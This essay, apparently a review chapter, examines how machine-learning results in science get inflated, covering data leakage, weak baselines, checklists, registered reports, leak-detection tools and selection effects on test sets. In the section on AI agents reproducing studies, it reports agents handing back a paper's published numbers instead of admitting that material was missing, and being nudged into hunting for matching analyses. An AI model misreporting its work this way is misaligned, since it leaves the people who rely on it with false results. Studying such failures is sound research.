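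The organisers reply that these systems are only a start. They kept the datasets small so that students could take part with a laptop, and they consider limited data realistic for engineering. Wyder and colleagues also announced a contest on real sea surface temperatures with withheld test data. Kutz and colleagues plan to combine a permanent set of toy systems with a changing selection of real problems, from robotics to smart buildings. These plans will answer the objection only when the real datasets have hidden tests and outside entrants.

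Even a realistic dataset may not test a model in the way scientists will use it. In one climate modelling contest, entrants built fast components to approximate small-scale processes that take too much computing power to simulate directly. The contest tested these components on their own. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* describes how scientists then put components inspired by the winning entries into a running climate model. Getting such components to run reliably there had been a major challenge, because a component's errors affect the rest of the model, which then supplies the component's next input.

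### Who runs the test, and who pays

Besides funding prizes, contest organisers have to prepare data, run baselines and check entries. The climate contest offered $50,000 in prizes, 50 times as much as the Lorenz one. Wyder and colleagues allowed up to 1,800 GPU-hours to find good settings for their first two toy systems alone. The Dutch national supercomputer supplied the computing, and the US National Science Foundation supported the project.

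Kutz and colleagues originally named Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit that runs biomedical contests, as the referee. Only Sage would have had access to the test data, and each team would have had to share its code. The later papers describe plans for contests on Kaggle instead. For the Lorenz contest, AI-DEEDS asked for a short paper with a link to either the code or the Kaggle submission, so entrants could take part without publishing their code.

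A lasting test also needs new data whenever entrants have learned too much about the old answers or the scores have stopped improving. New data are easy to produce for the Lorenz system, because the organisers can simulate another trajectory from a new starting state. Measurements from working reactors are scarce and usually belong to companies, so Price and colleagues rely mainly on simulations. A test with real reactor data would depend on operators agreeing to give their measurements to the referee.

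## Checklists, registered studies and automatic checks

A hidden test needs an outsider to run it, and most researchers will continue to test their own models. Other remedies let researchers run their own tests but require them to explain the test, commit to it in advance or submit it to an automatic check. In other sciences, journals that accept studies before the results are known publish far more negative results. The evidence for checklists is weaker and mostly concerns what researchers write down.

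### Forms that ask for an argument

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions about leakage. The answers should rule out their three types of leakage: mixed training and test data, illegitimate inputs and unrepresentative test sets. A researcher with hundreds of inputs may justify them in groups but has to cover them all, since a single bad input can cause leakage.

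They tried the sheet on the four flawed civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak. This is a weak test because they already knew the errors. They also concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, that a wrong answer may falsely reassure a reviewer, and that people with little training in machine learning may miss subtle leaks.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist by 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences. They drew on three older checklists and agreed on 32 items in eight groups, from the aims of the study to the limits of its findings. The table shows six of the items, with faults from earlier cases that an honest answer could reveal.

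| Item | What researchers report | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3g | Why the data represent the population in the claim | Comparing adults who have COVID-19 with healthy children |
| 5f | Why the baselines are appropriate | Comparing a war forecast only with a rule that always predicts peace |
| 6a | Why preparation and modelling used only the training data | Filling gaps in training and test data together |
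| 6b | How they handled duplicates and related cases | Putting concrete from one batch on both sides of the split |
| 6c | Why each input is legitimate | Predicting high blood pressure from the drugs that treat it |
| 8b | Where they do not expect the findings to hold | Offering a model from one hospital to all hospitals |

Answering item 6a truthfully would have exposed the error in the civil-war paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, who used the outcomes to fill in missing test values. They would have had to write that this step used the test data. They could hardly have overlooked the step, because another item lists the treatment of missing data among the steps to describe.

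Kapoor and colleagues let authors and referees decide which items in the REFORMS checklist are relevant to a study. They intend it for research that makes scientific claims, and expect only parts of it to help with methods research, such as work on learned fluid solvers. The case for REFORMS is based on expert agreement and experience with older checklists, not on a trial of REFORMS. In *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, its developers call a checklist "far from enough".

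Some checklist items take little more than a sentence to complete, but sharing code that others can run is much more work. Kapoor and colleagues describe a special journal issue on predicting children's life outcomes, whose editors tried to rerun the code for every paper before publication. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had succeeded with 7 of the 12 papers.

### A medical guideline, before and after

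Medicine has had reporting guidelines for much longer. TRIPOD+AI covers models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. It replaced a 2015 guideline that mainly addressed older statistical methods. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team began with 65 candidate items, consulted a panel open to researchers, clinicians, journal editors and patients, and ended with 27. A separate list of 13 items covers abstracts.

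*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compares the abstracts of 214 orthopaedic surgery studies from before the guideline with those of 308 from the first 18 months after it. No abstract in either group met all four criteria. The share that gave the numbers of both patients and outcomes rose from 33 to 40 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The share that gave at least the number of patients fell from 82 to 75 percent. Eighteen months is a short time, and some authors may have reported the missing details in the full paper.

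Full papers can be incomplete too. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* examines 53 studies predicting how COVID-19 patients would fare. Machine-learning studies followed 28 percent of TRIPOD+AI on average, and conventional studies followed 38 percent of the 2015 version. The two lists differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Many of the studies probably predate TRIPOD+AI, so the figures do not measure the guideline's effect.

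Neither study measured whether models became more accurate or claims more reliable. A researcher could complete all 27 items for a model with data leakage. The checklist would help only if readers noticed the leakage in the description or researchers noticed it while writing.

### Code, logs and scores at conferences

The best evidence that a checklist changes behaviour comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the necessary code and data. In 2019 the organisers introduced a reproducibility checklist that recommended but did not require sharing them, and the proportion rose to more than three quarters. There was no comparison group, so part of the rise may have happened anyway. The gain may not last, since code sharing fell at NeurIPS and four other conferences in 2025 even though such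 checklists had become standard.

Researchers who promise to share their data later usually don't. Kapoor and colleagues cite a check of 1,792 biomedical papers that offered data on request, in which 93 percent of authors did not provide the data.

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose two checks for papers whose authors cannot or will not release their code. In the first, authors would submit the logs their software already records during training and testing, and reviewers would compare these with the paper. In the second, authors would submit the model's predictions and the program that scores them, and a reviewer would run the program. When five experienced reviewers tried the second check, it took about five minutes with a short program and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one.

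These checks can catch copying errors and scores that no run produced, but they cannot reliably catch leakage, because a model affected by leakage still produces genuine logs and a correctly calculated score. Hicsonmez and colleagues also acknowledge that authors could forge the predictions.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

Reviewers judge a registered report's question and plan before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers keep to the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that the format launched in 2013 at the journal *Cortex* and that more than 300 journals now offer it. In ordinary preregistration, researchers file a plan in advance, but no journal promises to publish the outcome.

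Registered reports have a much lower share of positive results than other articles. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 other articles published in the same outlets around the same time. In the registered reports, 56 percent of the main results were negative, compared with 4 percent in the other articles. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose the format when they expect a negative result.

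An early version of the format, used in parapsychology, allows a cleaner comparison. *Registered reports* covers 60 papers on extrasensory perception and on moving objects by thought. In the registered papers, 8.4 percent of the statistical tests were significant, compared with 28.4 percent in the others, and the choice of topic did not explain the difference. If such powers don't exist, about 5 percent of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold, which is close to the rate in the registered papers.

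*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel or creative, despite a worry that a fixed plan makes research dull.

Few researchers preregister their studies when doing so is voluntary. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found preregistration in 10 percent of 2,006 sports science articles. Of the articles that stated a hypothesis, 55.5 percent found support for it, so a field can publish many negative results even when few of its researchers preregister.

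In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim recommend that machine-learning journals and conferences accept registered reports. They argue that careers in scientific machine learning depend on the presumption that it will be useful, so researchers who publish negative results weaken the case for their own field. Promising publication whatever the result removes part of this disincentive. They would also allow papers whose models fail to beat a baseline, and reject papers that evaluate their models badly. They admit that most of their reforms would benefit science rather than machine-learning researchers, who would have more work to do.

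Registration would be particularly useful against weak baselines, because a reviewer who knows numerical methods could ask for a better solver before the experiments begin, when the change is easy to make and nobody yet knows which method it will favour. However, many machine-learning datasets are already public and a model may train in minutes, so a researcher could secretly run the experiment, see that it works and then register it. This is harder in a laboratory study, which normally has no data until it starts. Registration also doesn't reveal a bug in code that follows the approved plan.

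In *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, Roth (2026) reports three predictions, recorded before running the relevant leakage experiments, about which practices would inflate a score. Two were right. The third was that stacking, which trains one model on the predictions of others, would leak, but it lowered the score slightly. Three predictions by one researcher are too few to show how well registration works, though writing them down beforehand makes it harder to present a surprising result as an expected one.

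McGreivy and Hakim's other structural proposal is for funding agencies to pay scientists to set challenge problems, as the organisers of the protein contest CASP do. They require that standard methods cannot solve the problem or are extremely slow and laborious at it, that solutions can be verified, and that scientists agree a solution would be valuable. Such a problem has either an obvious baseline or none, which leaves developers little room to pick a weak one.

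The first condition excludes much of what McGreivy and Hakim audited, including small two-dimensional flows that existing solvers handle well. They regard this exclusion as an advantage because it would steer researchers away from toy problems. However, it also means that challenge problems would not show whether a network is faster at a task that classical solvers already do well. Funded contests also have the weaknesses of other hidden-test contests, in which entrants have exploited the scoring rules.

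### Programs that search code for leaks

Software can check far more code than reviewers have time to read. Developers measure such tools by precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of real errors the tool finds. Older tools use fixed rules to trace data through a program. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, cites one such tool from 2022 that was 92.9 percent accurate on three types of leakage and another from 2024 with a precision of 93 percent.

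Samsonau's own tool uses a language model small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card. For each file, the model answers 66 questions, each about one kind of mistake, which a larger model generated in advance. This takes one to two and a half minutes per file. The tool was 97.7 percent accurate on the tests written for these questions. On code from published papers not used in its development, its precision was 54 percent, so almost half of its warnings were wrong or doubtful.

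People had labelled the leaks in one set of data-science notebooks, which allows a more detailed comparison. The table's last column gives the average inflation from similar leaks, as Roth reports in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*.

| Leak | Precision | Recall | Average rise in AUC in Roth's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing training and test data together | 65% | 100% | 0.005 at most |
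| Using the test data repeatedly to choose a model | 80% | 18% | 0.040 |
| Having the same rows in training and test data | No correct warnings | 0% | 0.004 to 0.024 |

The tool is therefore best at finding the kind of leak that usually matters least. It missed more than four in five cases of choosing a model using the test data. Of the 21 warnings it classed as critical in an earlier set of published papers, only 5 were correct.

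It found at least one real problem in 24 of the 32 papers from that set whose code it could analyse. But another language model judged which problems were real, and those it counted included inefficient code that doesn't affect a paper's conclusions. The tool requires little effort from authors, mostly to dismiss false warnings. Like the other tools of this kind, it can't detect from a program whether the data represent the right patients or whether a faster solver exists.

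Language models can also look for leakage in the paper itself. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models a paper that reported 99 percent accuracy at recognising gestures filmed from a drone. The data came from only six people, and the researchers had apparently split the video frames at random, so the same people appeared in both the training and test data. All six models identified the flaw.

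That is encouraging, because many papers come without code. But Varga's instructions asked specifically about leakage, and the experiment included no sound papers, so a model that reports leakage in every paper would have passed. This approach would also have missed the civil-war leaks, because nobody could see them in the text.

### Software that refuses a second test

Other programs are designed to prevent leakage while a researcher is working. In Roth's software, the researcher first splits the data into training, validation and test sets. The command that scores a model on the validation data can be run any number of times, but the one that scores the final model on the test data can be run only once for each test set. A second attempt produces an error, even if the model is different. The software also will not train a model on data that has not been through the splitting command.

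This blocks the most common way of choosing a lucky model. Authors have to do little more than learn a new set of commands, but they can easily get around the check by restarting the program and splitting the data again, which Roth lists among the known gaps. The software also can't detect an input that records the outcome under another name, or contamination that was in the data before loading. It would have accepted the already imputed dataset that two of the civil-war teams reused.

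Roth has not yet tested whether people who use the software make fewer errors, and says a controlled comparison is the next step. If that comparison shows no difference, Roth writes, the design would be correct but "practically inert".

*bioLeak* (2026) presents a package for biomedical data that can keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. After the model is trained, the package runs an audit for signs of leakage. The researcher has to specify which records come from the same patient or the same batch, so the package depends on someone knowing how the data were produced.

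### AI agents that rerun published studies

Rerunning a study used to take a specialist days or weeks, which is why few people did it. AI agents, language models that can write and run programs on their own, now do part of this work. How often they succeed depends heavily on what the authors released.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code of 54 papers. Except in ten tasks that lacked necessary material, they included only results that people could obtain identically in three runs. Claude Code got 93.4 percent of the individual results right, and every result right in 78.0 percent of the papers. Codex scored 62.1 and 35.8 percent. Its failures were often due to missing packages, or file paths that worked only on the original author's computer, which it could not fix.

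Machine-learning papers are harder to reproduce automatically. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) took one central result from each of 100 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 and had four agents try to reproduce it. None of the four was among the strongest models available, so their success rates are not an upper limit.

| What the authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
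| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Computing power was seldom the obstacle, since failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of their allowance. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper.

An agent's failure to reproduce a study is therefore weak evidence against it. In 2026 the AI company Hugging Face organised a mass rerun of papers from ICML, another leading conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports at least one confirmed claim in 51 percent of the papers examined and at least one refuted or contested claim in 23 percent. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

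An agent can also report the published number without reproducing it. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper to the files, Claude Code did slightly better overall but worse on the ten impossible tasks. It had always recognised that something was missing when it didn't have the paper, but with the paper it did so only 63.3 percent of the time and tended to give the published number instead. Subtle changes in the instructions could also push agents to search for an analysis that matched the published result. Salunkhe and colleagues guard against copying by having a separate language model trace every reported number to the run that produced it. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

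Better materials help a great deal. In *ReproBridge* (2026), agents first repaired the released code and wrote guides to it. All four models tested then averaged success rates above 90 percent, including those that had done poorly with the original code. If authors had an agent do this before publication, sharing usable code would take them much less work than it took the editors who spent 13 months on 12 papers. Conferences are also starting to make room for reproducibility studies. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces an official track for them, including those that use AI.

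Rerunning a paper's code tests only computational reproducibility, so any data leakage in the code will recur. An agent that works from the paper alone is more likely to expose a hidden error because it doesn't reuse the original code, but it also fails more often. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), the strongest models produced statistical estimates for social-science papers without seeing the code, and just over 40 percent of those estimates exactly matched the originals.

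Agents also have trouble judging what a result means. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 53 percent for the best agent. Some tasks provided the finished outputs, so the agent only had to decide whether they supported the claim of the paper being reproduced and justify its answer. Success rates on those tasks ranged from 36 to 45 percent.

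## Why the same faults recur when developers hold both training and test data

Even with checklists and automatic checks, researchers remain in charge of testing their own models. In most cases where a later test weakened or reversed a claim, the developers had chosen the test data and the baseline, and could see the answers. When developers have that much control, honest mistakes, missing expertise and selective reporting can all inflate a result.

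### The cases side by side

| Case | Who chose the test data | Who held the answers | Baseline | What later tests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war forecasts | Developers, from published datasets | Developers | Logistic models that nobody had tuned for forecasting | The large gains almost disappeared |
| COVID-19 scans | Developers, from merged public collections | Developers | Most claims were about accuracy alone | Networks lost about half their performance on outside images |
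| Fluid flow | Developers, who generated it | Developers | Weak in 60 of 76 articles | The standard solver won seven of ten re-tests |
| Structural design | Developers | Developers | Often slow code, or a run longer than necessary | One 134-fold speed-up fell to between 1.5 and 3.5, and other results were mixed |
| Gene changes, published models | Developers, from published experiments | Developers | Some were easy to beat | Sums and averages did as well or better on the usual metrics |
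| Virtual Cell Challenge | Arc Institute | Arc Institute | Average response | Most 2025 entries had larger errors than the average, and some exploited the scores |
| Chip placement | Google | Google | Annealing was probably too weak | On public circuits, annealing usually gave shorter wires |
| Lorenz contest | Organisers | Organisers | Simple forecasts, with no classical solver | Entrants fitted their forecasts to the scoring rules |
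| Protein structure | CASP organisers | Organisers and laboratories | All other entrants | AlphaFold 2's accuracy held up |
| Weather | Weather services | Nobody, when forecasts are issued in advance | A leading physics-based model | Learned forecasts were better for most quantities, but not all |

This pattern suggests that control over the test data causes inflated claims, but it can't prove it. Outsiders re-tested many of these claims because they already suspected a problem. Protein and weather researchers also have clear right answers to check predictions against, an advantage that doesn't depend on keeping the test data secret.

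Hiding the test answers doesn't prevent every fault either. Entrants exploited the metrics in both the Virtual Cell Challenge and the Lorenz contest. A hidden test would also have done little to correct most of the fluid-flow claims, because the problem was the baseline rather than the networks' predictions. The developers had compared the networks with the wrong solver, or with the right solver run at an unnecessarily high accuracy.

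### Honest error, missing expertise and selective reporting

The leak in the civil-war data looks like an honest error. The team that introduced it shared its dataset, and two other teams used the data without noticing the problem. Many of the COVID-19 researchers also seem not to have known that the images of healthy lungs in their data came from small children.

Many of the weak baselines in fluid flow result from a lack of expertise. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim attribute the choice of slow numerical methods mainly to this lack of expertise. They attribute comparisons at unequal accuracy more to researcher degrees of freedom combined with a preference for positive results.

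Selective reporting is usually hard to prove because outsiders don't see what researchers left out. The clearest evidence is a paper that includes the better comparison but gives it less prominence. McGreivy and Hakim found three articles that compared the new method with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the results or appendix, so the researchers must have known about the stronger baseline. For chip placement, outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, or whether any does, without the original circuits.

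Honest errors should sometimes make a new method look worse than it is, but they often make it look better, partly because researchers look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. Developers search the code for a bug when a new model does badly, but may go straight to writing the paper when it does surprisingly well.

Psychology offers some evidence of this asymmetry. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* draws on a program that recalculated the statistical tests in 45,144 articles. The articles reported 4.8 percent of the results that were nonsignificant on recalculation as significant, but only 0.3 percent of the significant ones as nonsignificant. The program misreads some tests and can't distinguish carelessness from deliberate rounding, but random typing errors would not produce such a large imbalance.

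### The best of ten equally good models

Selection can inflate a score even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a laboratory trains ten versions of a model, each of which would be right 80 percent of the time on an endless supply of cases. The laboratory tests them all on the same 200 cases. On average a version gets 160 right, but chance moves the count up or down. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

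√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The best of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ten versions of a model are each 80 percent accurate, the best score among them on 200 test cases will therefore average about 84 percent. If the baseline is also 80 percent accurate and the laboratory runs it only once, the paper will report, on average, a gain of about four points that does not exist. Anyone who reruns the winning version on the same 200 cases will get the same score.

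In practice, versions of a model tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so picking the best one raises the score less. If all ten made identical predictions, picking the best would gain nothing. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this overlap for 66 models that recognise objects in photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. The gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − correlation), so the best of the ten versions would score about 82.7 percent.

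Trying more versions raises the best score only slowly. If their errors are independent, even 1,000 versions would bring it to about 89 percent. A developer who uses each score to decide what to try next can inflate the best score more. Mania and colleagues note that in the worst case the inflation grows with the square root of the number of tries, so a hundred times as many tries could inflate the score ten times as much.

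### Luck in training, metrics and private tests

When Kutz and colleagues restarted training 1,000 times, the test errors ranged from about 29 to 185, with a mean of about 67. The best network was lucky, but it did follow the curve more closely than the others, unlike the winner in the ten-model example, which was lucky only in its test cases.

Nobody could have identified the best of the 1,000 networks without the test answers, so a scientist who trains the same network on a new problem should expect a typical result.

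Developers can also choose among metrics after seeing the results. Roth found that changing the metric changed the top-ranked model, or otherwise reversed the order of models, on 31 percent of the datasets in his experiments. A researcher who computes several reasonable metrics and emphasises the most favourable one is therefore more likely to find a win.

Independent evaluation doesn't prevent this selection if developers can keep their bad scores private. Chatbot Arena ranks AI chatbots by the votes of users who compare their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's scale. Experiments on the site confirmed that submitting several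 entries could raise the best score even when the entries were identical models.

### How journals select a second time

Suppose that ten laboratories each test ten models on 200 cases of their own, and each submits its best result. Every model is 80 percent accurate. If a journal publishes only the paper with the highest score, readers see the best of 100 scores, which will be about 87 percent on average if errors are independent. This can happen even if the laboratories don't know about each other and the journal's editors don't know that any laboratory trained more than one model.

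Real journals are less extreme, but they still publish mostly positive results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* examined all the statistical claims in 200 papers and estimated that 89.6 percent were significant. When researchers repeated some positive findings with new data, the median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

Some of that fall was bound to happen. Results that pass a threshold include more overestimates than underestimates, and the luck behind them doesn't carry over to new data. The researchers who ran the replications make this point, and also mention weak study designs and differences between the original and repeated studies. The fall therefore doesn't isolate the effect of journal selection.

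Machine learning has no comparably broad replication project, but McGreivy and Hakim found in their audit that articles with weak baselines tended to report larger improvements. If editors and readers prefer large improvements, they will tend to favour faulty comparisons unintentionally.

### Why a strong baseline rarely pays

A researcher who spends a week improving the baseline has one less week to improve the new model, and a stronger baseline can only shrink the reported gain. It may also turn a publishable improvement into a negative result. The main reward is a more convincing paper, but only if the reviewers know enough to recognise a strong baseline.

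In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 papers that criticised evaluations in many branches of machine learning, and found the expected faults recurring far beyond the natural sciences. Researchers often tuned their own method much more extensively than the baseline. In recommender systems, which suggest films or products to customers, a carefully tuned older method beat all the newer ones in the studies the review cites. In document search, a method from 2004 was better than every neural network developed up to 2019.

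In one area of image recognition, when tests gave each method the same underlying network and the same computing budget for tuning, the differences between the best methods became marginal. These examples show that under-tuned baselines are common, but they do not show whether researchers under-tune them to advance their careers or out of haste or habit.

Career incentives plausibly contribute, though the evidence is mostly indirect. McGreivy and Hakim argue that machine-learning venues reward novelty and positive results, so articles with weak baselines are more likely to reach prestigious venues and attract citations. They add that negative results may threaten careers and jobs in the field. The replication study in the social sciences similarly describes a research culture that rewards novel findings and discourages correcting errors.

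### Whether unreliable findings attract more citations

The citation counts in McGreivy and Hakim's list give mixed support to their argument. Of the 17 most cited articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 16 used a weak baseline. But articles with fair comparisons had a median of 25.5 citations, compared with 18.5 for those with weak baselines. The articles differ in age and topic, so these counts can't show how a weak baseline affects an article's influence.

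Larger studies of citations come from psychology and economics. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared 80 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also checked citations made after a replication had failed, and only 12 percent of these mentioned the failure.

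Experts who bet on the replications predicted the results fairly well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that reviewers may notice weak evidence but accept it when a finding is interesting enough. They could not test this explanation, and an interesting topic could attract both citations and riskier claims.

Other studies don't find that unreliable papers have an advantage. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* analysed 190 studies that had been retested, 80 of them successfully, and found that citation counts did not predict which would replicate. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate. It estimated that a published failure reduced a paper's yearly citations by an average of 14 percent, from about 24 to 21, and that the reduction grew over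 time. The study had no comparison group of papers that replicated, so other criticism of the same findings may have contributed to the decline.

Together, these studies suggest that a finding loses few citations after someone shows that it may be wrong. They don't establish that being wrong gains it citations. It is unknown whether the same holds for machine-learning methods, since users can abandon a program that fails on their own data more easily than they can abandon a psychological theory.

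Few researchers are paid to find such failures. Re-testing the fluid solvers took expertise, computing time and long correspondence with developers, and researchers usually get more credit for inventing a new solver than for re-testing an old one. But the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the large replication study in the social sciences, and weather services check their forecasts as part of their job.

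### ImageNet: years of reuse, but a stable ranking

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, should clearly show whether choosing models by their test scores always ruins those scores. For almost ten years, researchers developed image-recognition models while repeatedly checking them against the same 50,000 photographs, whose labels they could see. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs to find out how much of the progress was real.

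"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on 10,000 new photographs, collected from the same website and a similar period as the originals, using paid annotators who were given the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test photographs, and the model that had scored best on those dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. With 10,000 photographs, chance could account for only about one point of the drop.

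The order of the models barely changed, however. Recht and colleagues summarised the relationship in a formula:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that was 10 points better on the old photographs was about 11 points better on the new ones. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, yet their scores fell slightly less than those of early models. If adaptation had caused the fall, their scores should have fallen more.

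Roth cites the fall in accuracy as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues reject that explanation and think the new photographs were slightly harder. When they built another test set from the photographs that annotators recognised most reliably, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. They concede that reuse might have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which their comparison could not detect.

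### A selection error in the re-test

The new test set had its own selection problem. Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new photographs as difficult as the old ones by showing each candidate to at least ten annotators and recording how many agreed that it contained the object named in its label. But with so few annotators, some unclear photographs got high ratings by luck. This happened more often among the new photographs because the website they came from contained many more unclear photographs than ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most of theirs.

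Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed each photograph to 40 annotators. On average, 85.2 percent of the annotators recognised the object in an old photograph, but only 80.7 percent in a new one. After a statistical correction, about 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the average 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. Choosing from noisy scores and treating the chosen scores as exact can therefore exaggerate a failure in a re-test, just as it can exaggerate a success.

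### What protected the ImageNet ranking

The size of the test set probably explains much of this. Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could test 257,397 models on 50,000 images and still have a 95 percent chance that every score was within one percentage point of the true accuracy. The calculation assumes that models are typically 75.6 percent accurate and that developers do not use the test scores to design the next model. Because the models are similar to one another, researchers could test at least four times as many.

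Liao and colleagues cite studies that found little or no such inflation on several popular benchmarks besides ImageNet and in more than 100 Kaggle contests. Most of these tasks involved sorting cases into classes. Liao and colleagues warn that tasks where a model predicts a quantity may be more vulnerable. These include many scientific problems, such as predicting a flow or the activity of a gene.

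This evidence rules out the strongest version of the account, that access to the test answers is enough to make a ranking worthless. It also limits how much lucky selection can explain in the other cases. Choosing a good random seed can add a few points of accuracy, but it can't turn a sevenfold speed-up into a thousandfold one. The largest reversals came from weak baselines, leaks and unrepresentative data, which can all persist even when the test set is very large.

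### Small scientific datasets

The table shows the same calculation for ten models, each 80 percent accurate, on test sets of different sizes. All figures are in percentage points. The last column assumes that the models' mistakes overlap as much as those of the ImageNet models.

| Test cases | Typical chance variation in one score | Average gain from reporting the best of ten, independent mistakes | Same gain, overlapping mistakes |
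|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Many scientific test sets are closer in size to those at the top of this table than to those at the bottom. In Roth's experiments on real datasets, too, lucky seeds mattered mainly when the dataset was small.

The number of rows can also make a dataset look larger than it is. One civil-war test set had 896 rows but only 19 outbreaks of war. A researcher learns less from 200 scans of 20 patients than from one scan each of 200 patients, because scans of the same person are alike.

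Even an honest ranking is unstable with so few cases. If two equally good models each run once on 200 cases, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 4 points when their mistakes are independent, and about 2.5 points when their mistakes overlap as much as they do on ImageNet. A lead of 3 or 4 points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. The ImageNet models kept a stable order, but they differed by tens of points and were tested on thousands of photographs, so their stability is little evidence that a ranking of closely matched models on 200 cases would hold.

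Researchers may not notice the problem, because common methods understate the uncertainty. Roth checked the usual way of calculating a 95 percent confidence interval from cross-validation and found that the interval contained the true value only 55 percent of the time.

A laboratory can avoid selecting on test scores by using separate validation data to choose the best version of a model. But when there are only a few hundred cases, setting some aside leaves fewer for training and testing, and both become less reliable. For a rare disease or a rare kind of war, a convincing comparison may not be possible until more cases are available.
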